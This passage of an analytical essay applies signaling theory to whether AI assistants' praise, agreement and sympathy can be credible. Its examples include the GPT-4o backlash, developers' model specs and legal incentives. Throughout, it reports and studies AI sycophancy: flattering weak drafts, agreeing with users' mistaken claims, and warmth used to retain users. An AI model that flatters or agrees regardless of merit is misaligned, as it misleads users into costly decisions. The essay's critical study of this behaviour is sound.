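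Lachmann and colleagues then prove that the penalty can be less drastic. If the cost rises steeply enough just above the true value, honest signals can be as close to free as one likes. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, reach a similar result for a standard model of signaling between relatives, such as begging by chicks. In that model, honest signals can be free, and these free signals leave everyone better off than the costly ones biologists had previously studied.

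Lachmann and colleagues argue that whether a signal must be costly depends on whether the receiver can check it in time to punish a lie. A sparrow that doubts a rival's badge can start a fight, so the badge can be honest without being costly. A peahen can't learn about a peacock's genes until her chicks grow up, which is far too late to punish him, so his tail has to be costly in itself. The researchers expect people to fall back on costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims that nobody can check, and when a liar gains more from the lie than the punishment takes away.

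Punishment by receivers may also keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. Senders benefit from finding easier ways to produce a signal, which may eventually make it unreliable, but a sparrow can't make its rivals' attacks less painful. The freelancers' proposals lost much of their value because they became easier to produce, and employers turned to past records, which depend on other people's judgments.

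Production costs are especially impractical in language. Lachmann and colleagues imagine someone asking a relative for food by naming an item and a number. If saying "two" cost enough to stop a family that needs one goat from asking for two, it would cost too much to use when asking for two apples. The penalty has to depend on the whole claim, so it can come from listeners but not from the physical effort of speaking.

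#### Errors in the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists accepted the principle because they confused two of Zahavi's ideas. In 1975, Zahavi proposed that waste itself makes a signal reliable. In 1977, he proposed that animals adjust their displays to their condition because the same display costs a weak animal more than a strong one. Grafen took his 1990 model as a vindication of the handicap principle, and most biologists agreed, but Penn and Számadó show that it supports only the later idea. In the model, signals stay honest because the cost of displaying slightly more differs between animals. The signals are costly because of a separate assumption that the worst signalers bear no cost. Penn and Számadó also see no reason to call a display waste if an animal needs it to attract a mate.

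They also describe an earlier model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for food and each choose between two free signals. One signal comes to mean "strong" and the other "weak". A weak animal that bluffs will scare off other weak animals, but it will sometimes have to fight a strong one. It does better not to bluff if the expected harm from those fights is greater than the value of the extra food.

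This work defeats the claim that a signal must be expensive to send, but it leaves Spence's point about differences intact. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* summarizes a newer theory by Számadó, Zachar and Penn, in which deception thrives when individuals of different quality face the same trade-offs between investment and benefit. The emptiness view is therefore right about a developer that gains equally from praising good and bad stories. If the developer loses more by praising a bad one, praise can be both free and informative. (Számadó is an author of much of this work. That is a reason for some caution about its verdict on the history of the field, but hardly affects the proofs.)

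### Signals that a sender cannot fake

A toad's call reliably indicates its body size, apparently because a small toad's anatomy prevents it from making a large toad's call. Other toads can therefore rely on the call even if calling isn't wasteful and false calls aren't punished. Biologists call this an index signal. Penn and Számadó advise treating a supposed index as provisional until somebody demonstrates the physical constraint. Some theorists place constraints and costs on a continuum, with an index at the end where faking would be impossibly costly.

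An assistant's praise is far from being an index, because a language model can call any text "vivid". Specific details in a reply come closer. If the assistant points out that the narrator's sister dies on page 2 and phones home on page 9, it has almost certainly processed the story. That is strong evidence that it understood the story, but not that the story is good, since a capable reader can find a real strength in nearly any bad story. Detailed praise can therefore easily mislead a user, who takes evidence that the assistant read the work as evidence that the work is good.

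In the experiments on arithmetic and plain facts, the model's internal activity differed between true and false agreement. That difference may be something like an index, and reading it could show which kind of agreement the user was getting, unless later training changed the pattern.

### Reputation and how it can backfire

Reputation can give a speaker a reason to be honest even when its words are free and easy to fake. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who may be a friend with the listener's interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The two meet repeatedly, the stakes vary, and the listener finds out after each meeting whether the advice was true. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth about small matters, because a lie would ruin its chance to deceive the listener about a large one, so even an enemy's advice can be useful for a while.

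A good record is weaker evidence of friendship when enemies also tell the truth about small matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, and that friends always tell the truth. If enemies told the truth about small matters half the time, one true answer would raise this chance to 89%. If enemies always told the truth about small matters, it would still be 80% after a hundred true answers.

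An assistant can show the same pattern without any plan to deceive. Its developer can easily test it on capital cities and arithmetic and correct its mistakes, but nobody has an answer key for a stranger's short story. The assistant may therefore be very reliable about facts and still praise every draft. A user who trusts its praise because it gets facts right is relying on a record that doesn't cover its judgments of writing.

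#### When honest advisers hide good news

In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), concern for reputation makes a good adviser less honest. Morris considers a social scientist who has no racial prejudice but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so might lead a policymaker to suspect racism and ignore the scientist's later advice. The scientist may therefore hold back the conclusion, even though both of them want the best policy.

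The same problem can arise with praise. Suppose half of all reviewers are flatterers who praise every story, and the other half are honest and praise only the good ones, which are three in ten of all stories. The chance that a reviewer is honest falls from 50% to 23% after praise and rises to 100% after criticism. So an honest reviewer who wants the user to listen next time has a reason to criticize a good story. If every honest reviewer did so, the user could identify the honest reviewers from their criticism but would learn nothing from it about the stories. In Morris's model the listener later learns the truth, which weakens this temptation but doesn't remove it.

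A company that has been through a scandal over sycophancy might train its assistant to find fault with everything. Its criticism would then fail to distinguish good stories from bad ones, just as its praise did before. The alternative is calibrated disagreement, in which the assistant disagrees or criticizes as often and as firmly as merit warrants.

Caring about reputation doesn't always make a speaker less honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which the listener has some private information, and a speaker who wants strongly enough to seem honest reveals everything. A listener with independent knowledge is harder to impress by acting severe.

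#### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that employers can create pressure to agree by trying to reward good work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss and a worker each estimate an unknown number, such as the best setting for a design. The worker's estimate improves with effort, and the boss's is rougher. If nobody will learn the true number, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

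Now suppose the worker's careful analysis gives 40, but they have heard that the boss expects 60. Reporting 40 would look like careless work, so the worker reports something nearer 60. The boss hears a version of their own opinion and may take it as confirmation. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive pay, which weakens workers' reasons to be honest.

A person who rates an assistant's answers without knowing the truth is in the same position as the boss in the model. The worker has to guess what the boss thinks, but a user who writes that a landlord has two weeks to return a deposit has already told the assistant what they think. Asking how long the landlord has would not reveal that opinion. The model fits questions about stories better than questions about deposits, because the user can look up the law on deposits.

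### What an assistant's approval would need

Some users can check an assistant's record quickly. In the earlier example, assistant A praised 90% of bad drafts and assistant B praised 20%. Suppose a user thinks they are equally likely to be using A or B, and submits a draft they know is bad. If the assistant praises it, the odds that it is A become 4.5 to 1, and if it praises a second bad draft, they rise to about 20 to 1. But a beginner, who most needs a verdict, may not be able to recognize a bad draft. And an assistant that is frank about an obviously terrible story may still flatter a mediocre one.

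The scale on which assistants operate makes up for some of this. One user sees only a few of a model's verdicts, but the same model talks to millions of people, and a tester can send it thousands of drafts of known quality, which nobody could do with a friend. The resulting record applies to only one version of the model, though, and the developer can replace that version overnight.

A user who catches a model flattering them can complain or close the window, but the model loses nothing and may give the next user the same compliment. Its approval could still be honest. Training shapes a model's habits before any user meets it, much as evolution shaped sparrows' badges over generations of fights. If training penalized undeserved praise heavily enough, the model could be honest without facing any penalty during the conversation.

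However, the penalty must fall on the right mistakes. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a used car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was told 30 by the dealer will be angry to learn the truth, but one who was told 10 won't be, though both figures were off by the same amount. People punish the false claims that hurt them, but the harm from an assistant's overpraise is hard to trace and the praise is pleasant, so someone who later realizes that it overpraised a story may feel little anger. The same person may rate accurate criticism poorly as soon as they read it, and a developer that trained on such ratings would be penalizing honesty.

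Suppose undeserved approval gains the developer g, perhaps through a return visit. The user discovers the error with probability p, and each discovery costs the developer L. Undeserved approval doesn't pay if

p × L > g

Suppose g is 1. If half of all false agreements about deposits are exposed, the penalty L must be more than 2. If only one in fifty inflated verdicts on stories is exposed, L must be more than 50. If no event could expose insincere sympathy, p is 0 and no penalty is large enough. Closer alignment between the developer's interests and the user's lowers g, and if g falls below zero, approval needs no penalty to keep it honest.

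For approval to be credible, the user would also need to know roughly what the source's habits are. Even deserved praise from assistant B is weaker evidence if the user thinks it might have come from assistant A.

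## The view that warmth has value without being a signal

An assistant's sympathy might do the user good even if nothing could ever expose it as insincere. Music can calm someone after a bad day without telling them anything about the day. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) defends kind words from machines on similar grounds. It leaves open whether an AI can empathize, referring only to "expressions of empathy", and argues that people who receive these expressions can feel understood and cared for.

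### What people gain from sympathy that costs nothing

An assistant's sympathy is poor evidence of commitment because it takes no effort or sacrifice, but Inzlicht and colleagues see an advantage in this. People tire of empathizing and tend to avoid it with strangers. They empathize more readily with their own ethnic, racial or religious group, and sometimes treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. The researchers gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic experiments on empathy and found none of these limits in its replies. A program doesn't get tired, but a few informal trials of one model are weak evidence that it has no biases.

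Asking another person for sympathy also burdens the person who asks. People often tell a virtual agent more than they would tell a person, because they worry less about being judged. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds that help from another person can create an obligation to return it, while help from a program does not. A user who has already called the same colleague three times this week about a friend's silence might reasonably talk to the assistant instead.

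Inzlicht and colleagues concede that an AI's sympathy could do harm. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy inadequate. They may get out of practice at comforting others, as drivers who rely on GPS may lose their sense of direction. A company could use an assistant's warmth to manipulate its users. And an assistant that always sympathizes may never object, even when a user wants to exploit somebody close to them.

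### A crowd and a placebo

An AI's warm words can be good even if nobody means them. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares AI empathy to the wisdom of crowds. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about an animal's weight at a livestock fair, and their average was very close to the actual weight. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that a language model similarly wears the "sharp edges" off individual human responses. The result can be better than what most friends would write, just as the average guess can be more accurate than most individual guesses.

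The comparison is loose because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If most people rush to give advice when they should listen, the average reply will also give advice too soon.

Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo, and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it. A common objection to placebos is that the doctor has to deceive the patient. Inzlicht and colleagues rule out deception by insisting that users know the sympathy comes from a source that probably has no emotions. An assistant that meets this condition is more like an open-label placebo, which people take after being told it has no active ingredient.

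*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. On average, open-label placebos improved outcomes by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups, a small effect. The effect was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes and 0.09 for physiological and behavioral measures, which was not statistically significant. This pattern would weaken the case that a treatment cures disease, but it matters less for comfort, which is mostly about how someone feels.

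Participants in the trials knew whether they were getting a placebo, which is hard to avoid, so excitement in one group and disappointment in the other could have affected their reports. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias. Half of the trials lasted a week or less, so they are also a poor guide to what happens when someone seeks comfort from an assistant every evening for a year.

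The effect of an open-label placebo may also depend on what researchers say when they give it. Most gave participants reasons to expect a benefit, such as that placebo effects are powerful and that the body responds automatically. The average effect in these trials was 0.38. In the eight comparisons without such encouragement, it was 0.11 and may have been zero, though with so few of these comparisons the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Open-label placebos may therefore depend on participants believing that the treatment will help, even though they know it is a placebo.

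An honest company could tell users, "This program has no feelings, but many people feel better after telling it their troubles." A user who is comforted partly because they believe this is relying on information from the company, or from any trials it can cite, but the sympathy itself doesn't have to be evidence of anything.

An assistant's reply also differs from a placebo because it has content. A question that leads the user to work out what hurts most about the friend's silence could help even if the user expected nothing from it, as a well-designed diary could.

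### Comfort from a source the user knows

People have knowingly confided in programs since the first chatbot, ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wanted to show that communication between people and machines was superficial. According to *To chat or bot to chat*, his assistant understood the program's purpose and limits but began telling it personal things anyway. One ChatGPT user in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* knew that no human was replying, but still "felt cared for and listened to".

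In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, Keung and So (2025) had 110 people in Hong Kong talk to the same GPT-4 counselor, but told some that it was human and others that it was an AI. Those who were told it was an AI rated its support lower. The study still found a significant fall in stress, which suggests that a chatbot can comfort people who doubt its help. But everyone had a conversation, so the study can't show how much their stress would have fallen without one.

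### Acceptance that carries no verdict

In some settings people want a response that doesn't depend on merit. The psychologist Carl Rogers held that therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard", which means accepting them as people whatever they have done. A client who admits to reading a partner's private messages should meet the same acceptance as one who describes a kindness. This acceptance therefore gives no evidence of good conduct, as Rogers intended. Clients can speak more freely when they don't have to earn approval.

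Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, argues that an assistant that is warm to everybody can't offer acceptance, because acceptance is voluntary and means something only if the other party could have disapproved. In signaling terms, a therapist's regard is evidence that the therapist has heard the worst and still values the client, though it isn't evidence about the client's conduct. An assistant's regard isn't evidence about the user's conduct or about the assistant itself.

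Kreitmair acknowledges that some patients find chatbots soothing, so the disagreement is partly about what patients ought to get. The argument is most convincing in clinics, where patients can reasonably expect another person to take their concerns seriously. Kreitmair describes Linda, an AI nurse that the company Hippocratic AI promotes with a recorded demonstration. In the video, Linda asks a heart patient how many grandchildren he has and what breed his dog is, then turns to his medications. A caption reads "Gets to know the patient", which is false if Linda can't know anyone. A user who complains to an assistant about a friend at night may want only to calm down enough to sleep, and Kreitmair's argument gives them little reason not to use it for that.

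Even in therapy, some comfort comes from reactions that depend on the facts. *A bridge, not a destination* quotes a YouTube commenter who said that their healing started with a therapist's horror at what they had been through as a child. The horror presumably helped because the therapist would not have reacted that way to an ordinary childhood. An assistant that says "how awful" to everyone can't confirm in the same way that a childhood was unusually bad.

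### How far the defense reaches

Open-label placebos, which patients know are placebos, suggest a way to test which kind words can have value without being signals. The test is whether the words would still have their intended effect if the assistant's reply were honestly labeled as not being a signal.

Sympathy can pass this test. An AI might say, "I reply like this to everyone who is upset. This sounds painful." The first sentence takes away some of the reply's value, but the user may still find it a relief to have described the problem and received a gentle answer.

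Agreement is no longer useful once the user knows the AI would have agreed anyway. Suppose a user asks whether their landlord has two weeks to return a deposit, and the AI replies, "I would agree with you whether or not you were right. Yes, your landlord has two weeks." The user wanted to know the deadline, and this answer doesn't help. It can comfort only a user who believes it, and if it is wrong, that user may put off a complaint until it is too late. Praise for a story mostly loses its value too, since few writers would enjoy hearing "vivid" from a reader who had just admitted to calling every story vivid.

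Some encouragement has value without being a signal. Spectators at a marathon cheer for everyone, and runners who know this still get a lift from it. But if a spectator shouts "nearly there!" with ten miles to go, a runner who believes it may speed up too soon. When an AI tells a user to "keep writing", that is like the cheering, but "a magazine will take this" is a forecast, and the user needs it to be accurate.

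Treating encouragement as evidence can lead a user to make a bad decision. Suppose a user is deciding whether to pay an editor $400, and the editing would be worth $1,000 to them if the story is good and nothing if it is bad. In the earlier example, the story had a 31% chance of being good after praise from assistant A, so the editing is worth $310 on average and the user should keep the money. A user who is carried away by the praise might put the chance at 60%, value the editing at $600 and pay, losing $90 on average, whereas one who enjoyed the praise without believing it would lose nothing.

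In practice, warmth and agreement overlap. When an assistant tells a user "You didn't deserve that" about a friend's behavior, it sounds sympathetic, but it also takes the user's side without having heard the friend's account. Developers may also find the two hard to separate, since models trained to be warmer also became more sycophantic.

### Whether comfort depends on feeling valued

A critic can reply that even sympathy comforts people only because they take it as a sign that they matter to someone, as Perry's argument from scarcity implies. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that recipients may feel most cared for when they feel uniquely important, and call this an open question. If the critic is right, an assistant comforts users only because they mistakenly believe they matter to it, and they would lose that comfort if they understood the assistant better.

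Inzlicht and colleagues point out that people become absorbed in television characters they know to be fictional. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, similarly mention people who cry at the end of the film *The Iron Giant*. These examples show that people can care about someone they know isn't real. But the user of an assistant is receiving sympathy rather than feeling it for a character, so the examples don't show that people can feel cared for by someone who isn't real.

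A better reply is that comfort may have several sources, including feeling valued. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which venting to an AI reduced young adults' negative feelings more than the alternative did, but didn't significantly improve their sense of social support. If their relief had come from feeling valued, that sense should probably have improved too. Putting anger into words and getting a fitting answer may be enough to reduce it. This is only one experiment, and it could have missed a small improvement in perceived support.

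Loneliness is a harder case for this reply, because it is largely the feeling of not mattering to anyone. Still, AI seems to relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person.

Studies that follow people for longer are less encouraging. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Those who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated later. Chatbot use didn't predict a significant change on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that users of Character.AI who kept relying on it for companionship had less contact with people and lower well-being about a year later, though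 only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Neither study assigned people to use chatbots or avoid them, so neither can rule out that the isolation and low well-being came before the chatbot use.

These findings would fit together if an assistant relieved loneliness for an evening but left its cause in place. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, so a user who feels better after talking to the assistant may not try the silent friend again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that 28 days of personal conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray, in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, expect people to stop asking each other for empathy and to stop giving it, because asking often imposes on the other person and may bring unwanted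 advice.

### Developing human empathy instead

Landes and Everett think the debate has focused too much on whether AI should provide empathy. They call an assistant's empathy fake and object that using it as a substitute "cheapens empathy" by turning a way of connecting with people into something that companies sell. But a therapist who charges by the hour can still care about a client, and the objection doesn't show that an assistant's sympathy fails to comfort people. It is more persuasive as a warning about institutions, since a hospital that can buy soothing words cheaply has less reason to give its nurses time to talk.

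Landes and Everett would prefer to use AI to help people become more empathetic. Trainee nurses already practice by acting out conversations with patients, and a language model could play the patient or ask questions that make the trainee think harder about what the patient is going through. Any empathy the trainee developed would be real, even though the model's part in the exercise was fake. Landes and Everett compare that empathy to five dollars, which is worth the same whether the person earned, found or stole it.

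A user could practice in the same way before writing to the silent friend. If the assistant played the friend and reacted badly to an accusing message, the user might learn to ask what had been going on in the friend's life. The user would still have to write the real message. Unlike an apology written by a chatbot, that message would take some effort and understanding, so the friend could treat it as evidence of both.

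Landes and Everett are unsure whether such training would work. They think casual use of a chatbot is extremely unlikely to make anyone more empathetic, because people tend to put less effort into tasks when a chatbot helps. Text also leaves out the facial expressions and hesitations that people have to learn to read. And someone who practices with a chatbot that never loses patience may have less patience with people, who are harder to talk to.

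## The view that credibility must come from the company

Sympathy can comfort a user without being evidence of anything, but someone deciding whether to send a story to a magazine needs a verdict they can believe. On the fourth view, a verdict is credible only if somebody stands to lose when it is wrong. An assistant has no money to lose and no reputation separate from its maker's, but the company that makes it could lose revenue, users and its good name, and face legal costs. So when the assistant calls the story vivid, the user should ask what policy produced the praise and what would happen to the company if that policy were bad.

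### What a commitment can achieve

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analyzes a sender who commits to a policy in advance. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires a full report of the results. The judge knows this and still convicts more defendants than are guilty.

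The example carries over to drafts. Suppose three in ten are good, and the user will submit a draft to a magazine if the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. The company wants submissions, perhaps because it sells a submission service. If it can't commit to anything, it will praise every draft, so the user learns nothing from the praise and submits nothing. If it can bind itself publicly, its best policy is to praise every good draft and as many bad ones as the user will tolerate. Calling that share of bad drafts x,

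0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.5

which gives x = 3/7. Out of 1,000 drafts, the assistant praises all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. Praise comes 60% of the time and is right half the time, which is just enough for the user to act on it.

| Policy | Drafts praised per 1,000 | Chance a praised draft is good | Drafts submitted | Right decisions by the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise everything | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 700 |
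| Praise all good drafts and 3/7 of bad ones | 600 | 0.50 | 600 | 700 |
| Assistant B from the earlier example | 380 | 0.63 | 380 | 800 |
| Praise only good drafts | 300 | 1.00 | 300 | 1,000 |

Commitment therefore makes praise credible without making it fully honest. The last column is worse news for the user, who makes no more right decisions than someone who ignored the assistant and never submitted anything. The company takes the whole gain. (The user does learn something for certain when the assistant withholds praise, because it never withholds praise from a good draft.)

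Users get a better policy from the company by being harder to persuade. If they submitted a draft only when the probability that it was good was at least 0.75, the company could praise at most one in seven bad drafts.

All of this depends on the company keeping its word. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known, but a company whose users trust its praise can gain by quietly praising more. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines partial trust, using the example of a central bank that sometimes follows its official method and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants. In the drafts example, if users think there is an 80% chance that the published policy governs a reply and a 20% chance that the assistant would praise anything, the company must publish a stricter policy, praising only 2/7 of bad drafts, for its praise to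 be believed. If users' trust in the policy falls below 4/7, or about 57%, even a promise to praise only good drafts won't persuade them to submit a draft.

### What companies have promised

The closest things to such policies are documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", and its rules differ for agreement, praise and sympathy.

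The rule on agreement is the firmest. The factual part of an answer should not change with the wording of the question or the user's opinion. A user who says a landlord has two weeks to return a deposit should be given the same deadline as one who asks what the deadline is.

OpenAI wants the assistant to give constructive feedback and not to be "a sponge that doles out praise". One of its examples is a haiku about eating McRib fries in a hotel room, which breaks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the syllables. It approves one that mentions them and suggests adding a sensory detail, but that also calls the poem "unique and evocative". So the example requires criticism alongside praise, but doesn't show weak work getting less praise. A user could learn something from the criticism in such a reply, but very little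 from the compliments.

OpenAI allows its models to express sympathy but not to tell white lies. When a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the approved reply is kind but doesn't predict what she will do. Replying "I'm sure she'll forgive you" would break the rule.

These rules are defaults, and a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can explicitly override them. OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it will never use its hidden instructions to ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That last phrase leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

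In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is both exceptionally helpful and honest. According to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and counts deliberately vague answers that placate people as a breach of honesty. Anthropic says openly that it needs revenue, because commercial success pays for its research and gives it more influence over the industry. This confirms that the company has something to gain from pleasing users.

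In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI found only two developers that had published anything of this kind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which promises outsiders can test

The promise about agreement is easy to test. Anyone can ask the same question twice, once with a wrong opinion attached, and compare the answers. The promise about praise is harder to test, because the tester needs drafts whose quality is already known. A promise about what a company intends to optimize for is harder still, because the evidence is in training data and internal decisions that outsiders can't see. Chan separates evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes inside a company, and finds serious gaps in both.

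OpenAI has published a test of its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the *Model Spec*. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Outsiders can run the test, and the instructions in *Model Spec Evals* include a sample run in which the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 62%.

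That openness counts in OpenAI's favor, but a user whose story the assistant has praised needs to know how often it praises bad stories, and an overall score of 87% is compatible with almost any rate. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

Anthropic has released figures that come closer. Willison (2026) quotes its study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged sycophancy partly by whether praise was proportional to merit, and found it in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The last two figures are more believable because a company trying only to look good would probably not have published them. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement on the same private conversations.

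A published policy also differs from the commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model because its author can rewrite it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions of the *Model Spec* between September 2025 and August 2026, the latest of which clarifies how assistants should handle false premises. Users can see these changes, but a commenter quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that publishing the full text is of little use unless the company also commits to keep publishing it. Without that commitment, the company could start keeping the real version secret without breaking any promise.

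OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* a target and says its models don't yet fully meet it. This is honest, but it makes the document hard to violate. Chan worries that pressure to prove compliance could make this problem worse, because developers might word their promises vaguely or leave out the ones they expect to miss. A developer under that pressure would be more likely to promise to "give constructive feedback" than to "praise no more than one bad draft in five".

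### The protest of August 2025

The fear of losing users might bind a company even if written promises don't. OpenAI saw how users react to a less effusive model in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o, whose flattery had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update that April.

Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Fortune (2026) reports that Altman answered on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option and said it would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Some users had already begun setting up their own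 version on their computers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user didn't care that the new model was more intelligent, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Others objected mainly to having no choice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also describes broken workflows and anger that the change came without warning. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how strongly some people felt but not how common those feelings were.

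A larger study found a similar reaction. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, the arrival of GPT-5 and a 2023 update that removed erotic roleplay from the companion app Replika. Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 15% on the ChatGPT forum and 20% on the Replika forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these words are not diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users.

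None of this measures how many customers left. Angry users who stay and keep paying cost a company much less than users who cancel.

Some of the users also reasoned the opposite way from what the fourth view recommends. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarizes research from the MIT Media Lab on five online communities, where many people thought of their companion as separate from the company that ran it, which let them believe that the company had trapped or censored a companion who still existed. Someone who thinks this way will blame the company for a cold reply without crediting its training for a warm one.

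### Was the colder model a costly signal?

OpenAI gave up some of its users' affection to offer a model that flattered less. This is evidence of good intentions only if a company with worse intentions would have been less likely to do the same.

Suppose any company that makes its model less flattering loses users worth 3. A company that wants its answers to be trusted expects a long-term benefit of 4 from the change, while one that cares only about time spent in the app expects 1. Only the first would make the change, so making it would reveal the company's aims, just as spending an evening on a condolence letter shows that the writer values the friendship. But a third company might expect a benefit of 4 because its old model is expensive or could lead to lawsuits. If such companies are common, the change reveals much less about a company's aims. Some ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI was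 sending their questions to cheaper models.

The signal is also weaker if OpenAI didn't foresee the loss, because accepting a loss reveals something about a company only when the company expects it. The speed of OpenAI's reversal suggests that it hadn't expected such a reaction, and restoring GPT-4o spared it much of the loss. The retirement in February 2026 is somewhat better evidence, because by then OpenAI knew how attached some people were. But it had waited and watched the model's usage, so it could choose a time when it would lose few customers.

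It is also unclear what the users were giving up. They complained that GPT-5 was cold, uncreative and inattentive to their feelings, and hardly anyone was asking for undeserved praise. A company could answer those complaints by restoring warmth while keeping the model's verdicts strict, if it could train the two separately. OpenAI has since given users a setting for warmth and, in January 2026, made the default personality of one model more conversational. Users can't tell from either change whether praise became easier to earn.

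### Revenue and the law

The main objection to the fourth view is that a company's stake can reward flattery over honesty. People tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so a company that depends on their return visits may lose more if its chatbot criticizes a bad story than if it praises it. A reputation for being pleasant is worth money too, and a company can protect it by flattering everyone. The company's stake supports honest praise only if users leave when they discover flattery, but some #Keep4o protesters threatened to leave when they got less of it. One was already thinking of switching to Google's Gemini.

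This objection is weaker for agreement, since a business customer misled about a deadline can cancel its contract. It is strongest for sympathy, because many protesters minded losing the warm tone itself.

Legal penalties could change a company's incentives because they don't depend on what users enjoy. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the *Model Spec*, so it evidently takes the risk seriously. In the United States, the general ban on deceptive business practices already covers false advertising about AI. The Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. An advertisement saying that an assistant never flatters could also be deceptive if the company hadn't tested that claim. A regulator would have a weaker case against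 a document that describes its contents as a target.

Under a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must give regulators a specification of how each model should behave. According to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the signatories include Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and full enforcement of the Act's obligations is expected to start in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But Chan notes that the duty to document whether a model follows its specification probably covers only behavior linked to the large-scale risks named in the code. Those risks include harmful manipulation, though flattery such as calling a dull story vivid would rarely qualify.

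Legal pressure can also change a model's warmth without making its approval more honest. Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023 after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Italy later fined the app's maker €5 million, but the case did not concern whether the app's compliments were true.

Unlike users and outside testers, a regulator can demand a company's internal documents. If a company promised not to train its AI to increase time spent in the app and its records showed that it had, the regulator could punish it, even though nobody outside the company could have tested the promise. An individual compliment on a user's story is much harder to punish, because someone would first have to prove that the story was bad.

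## Does an assistant's approval depend on merit?

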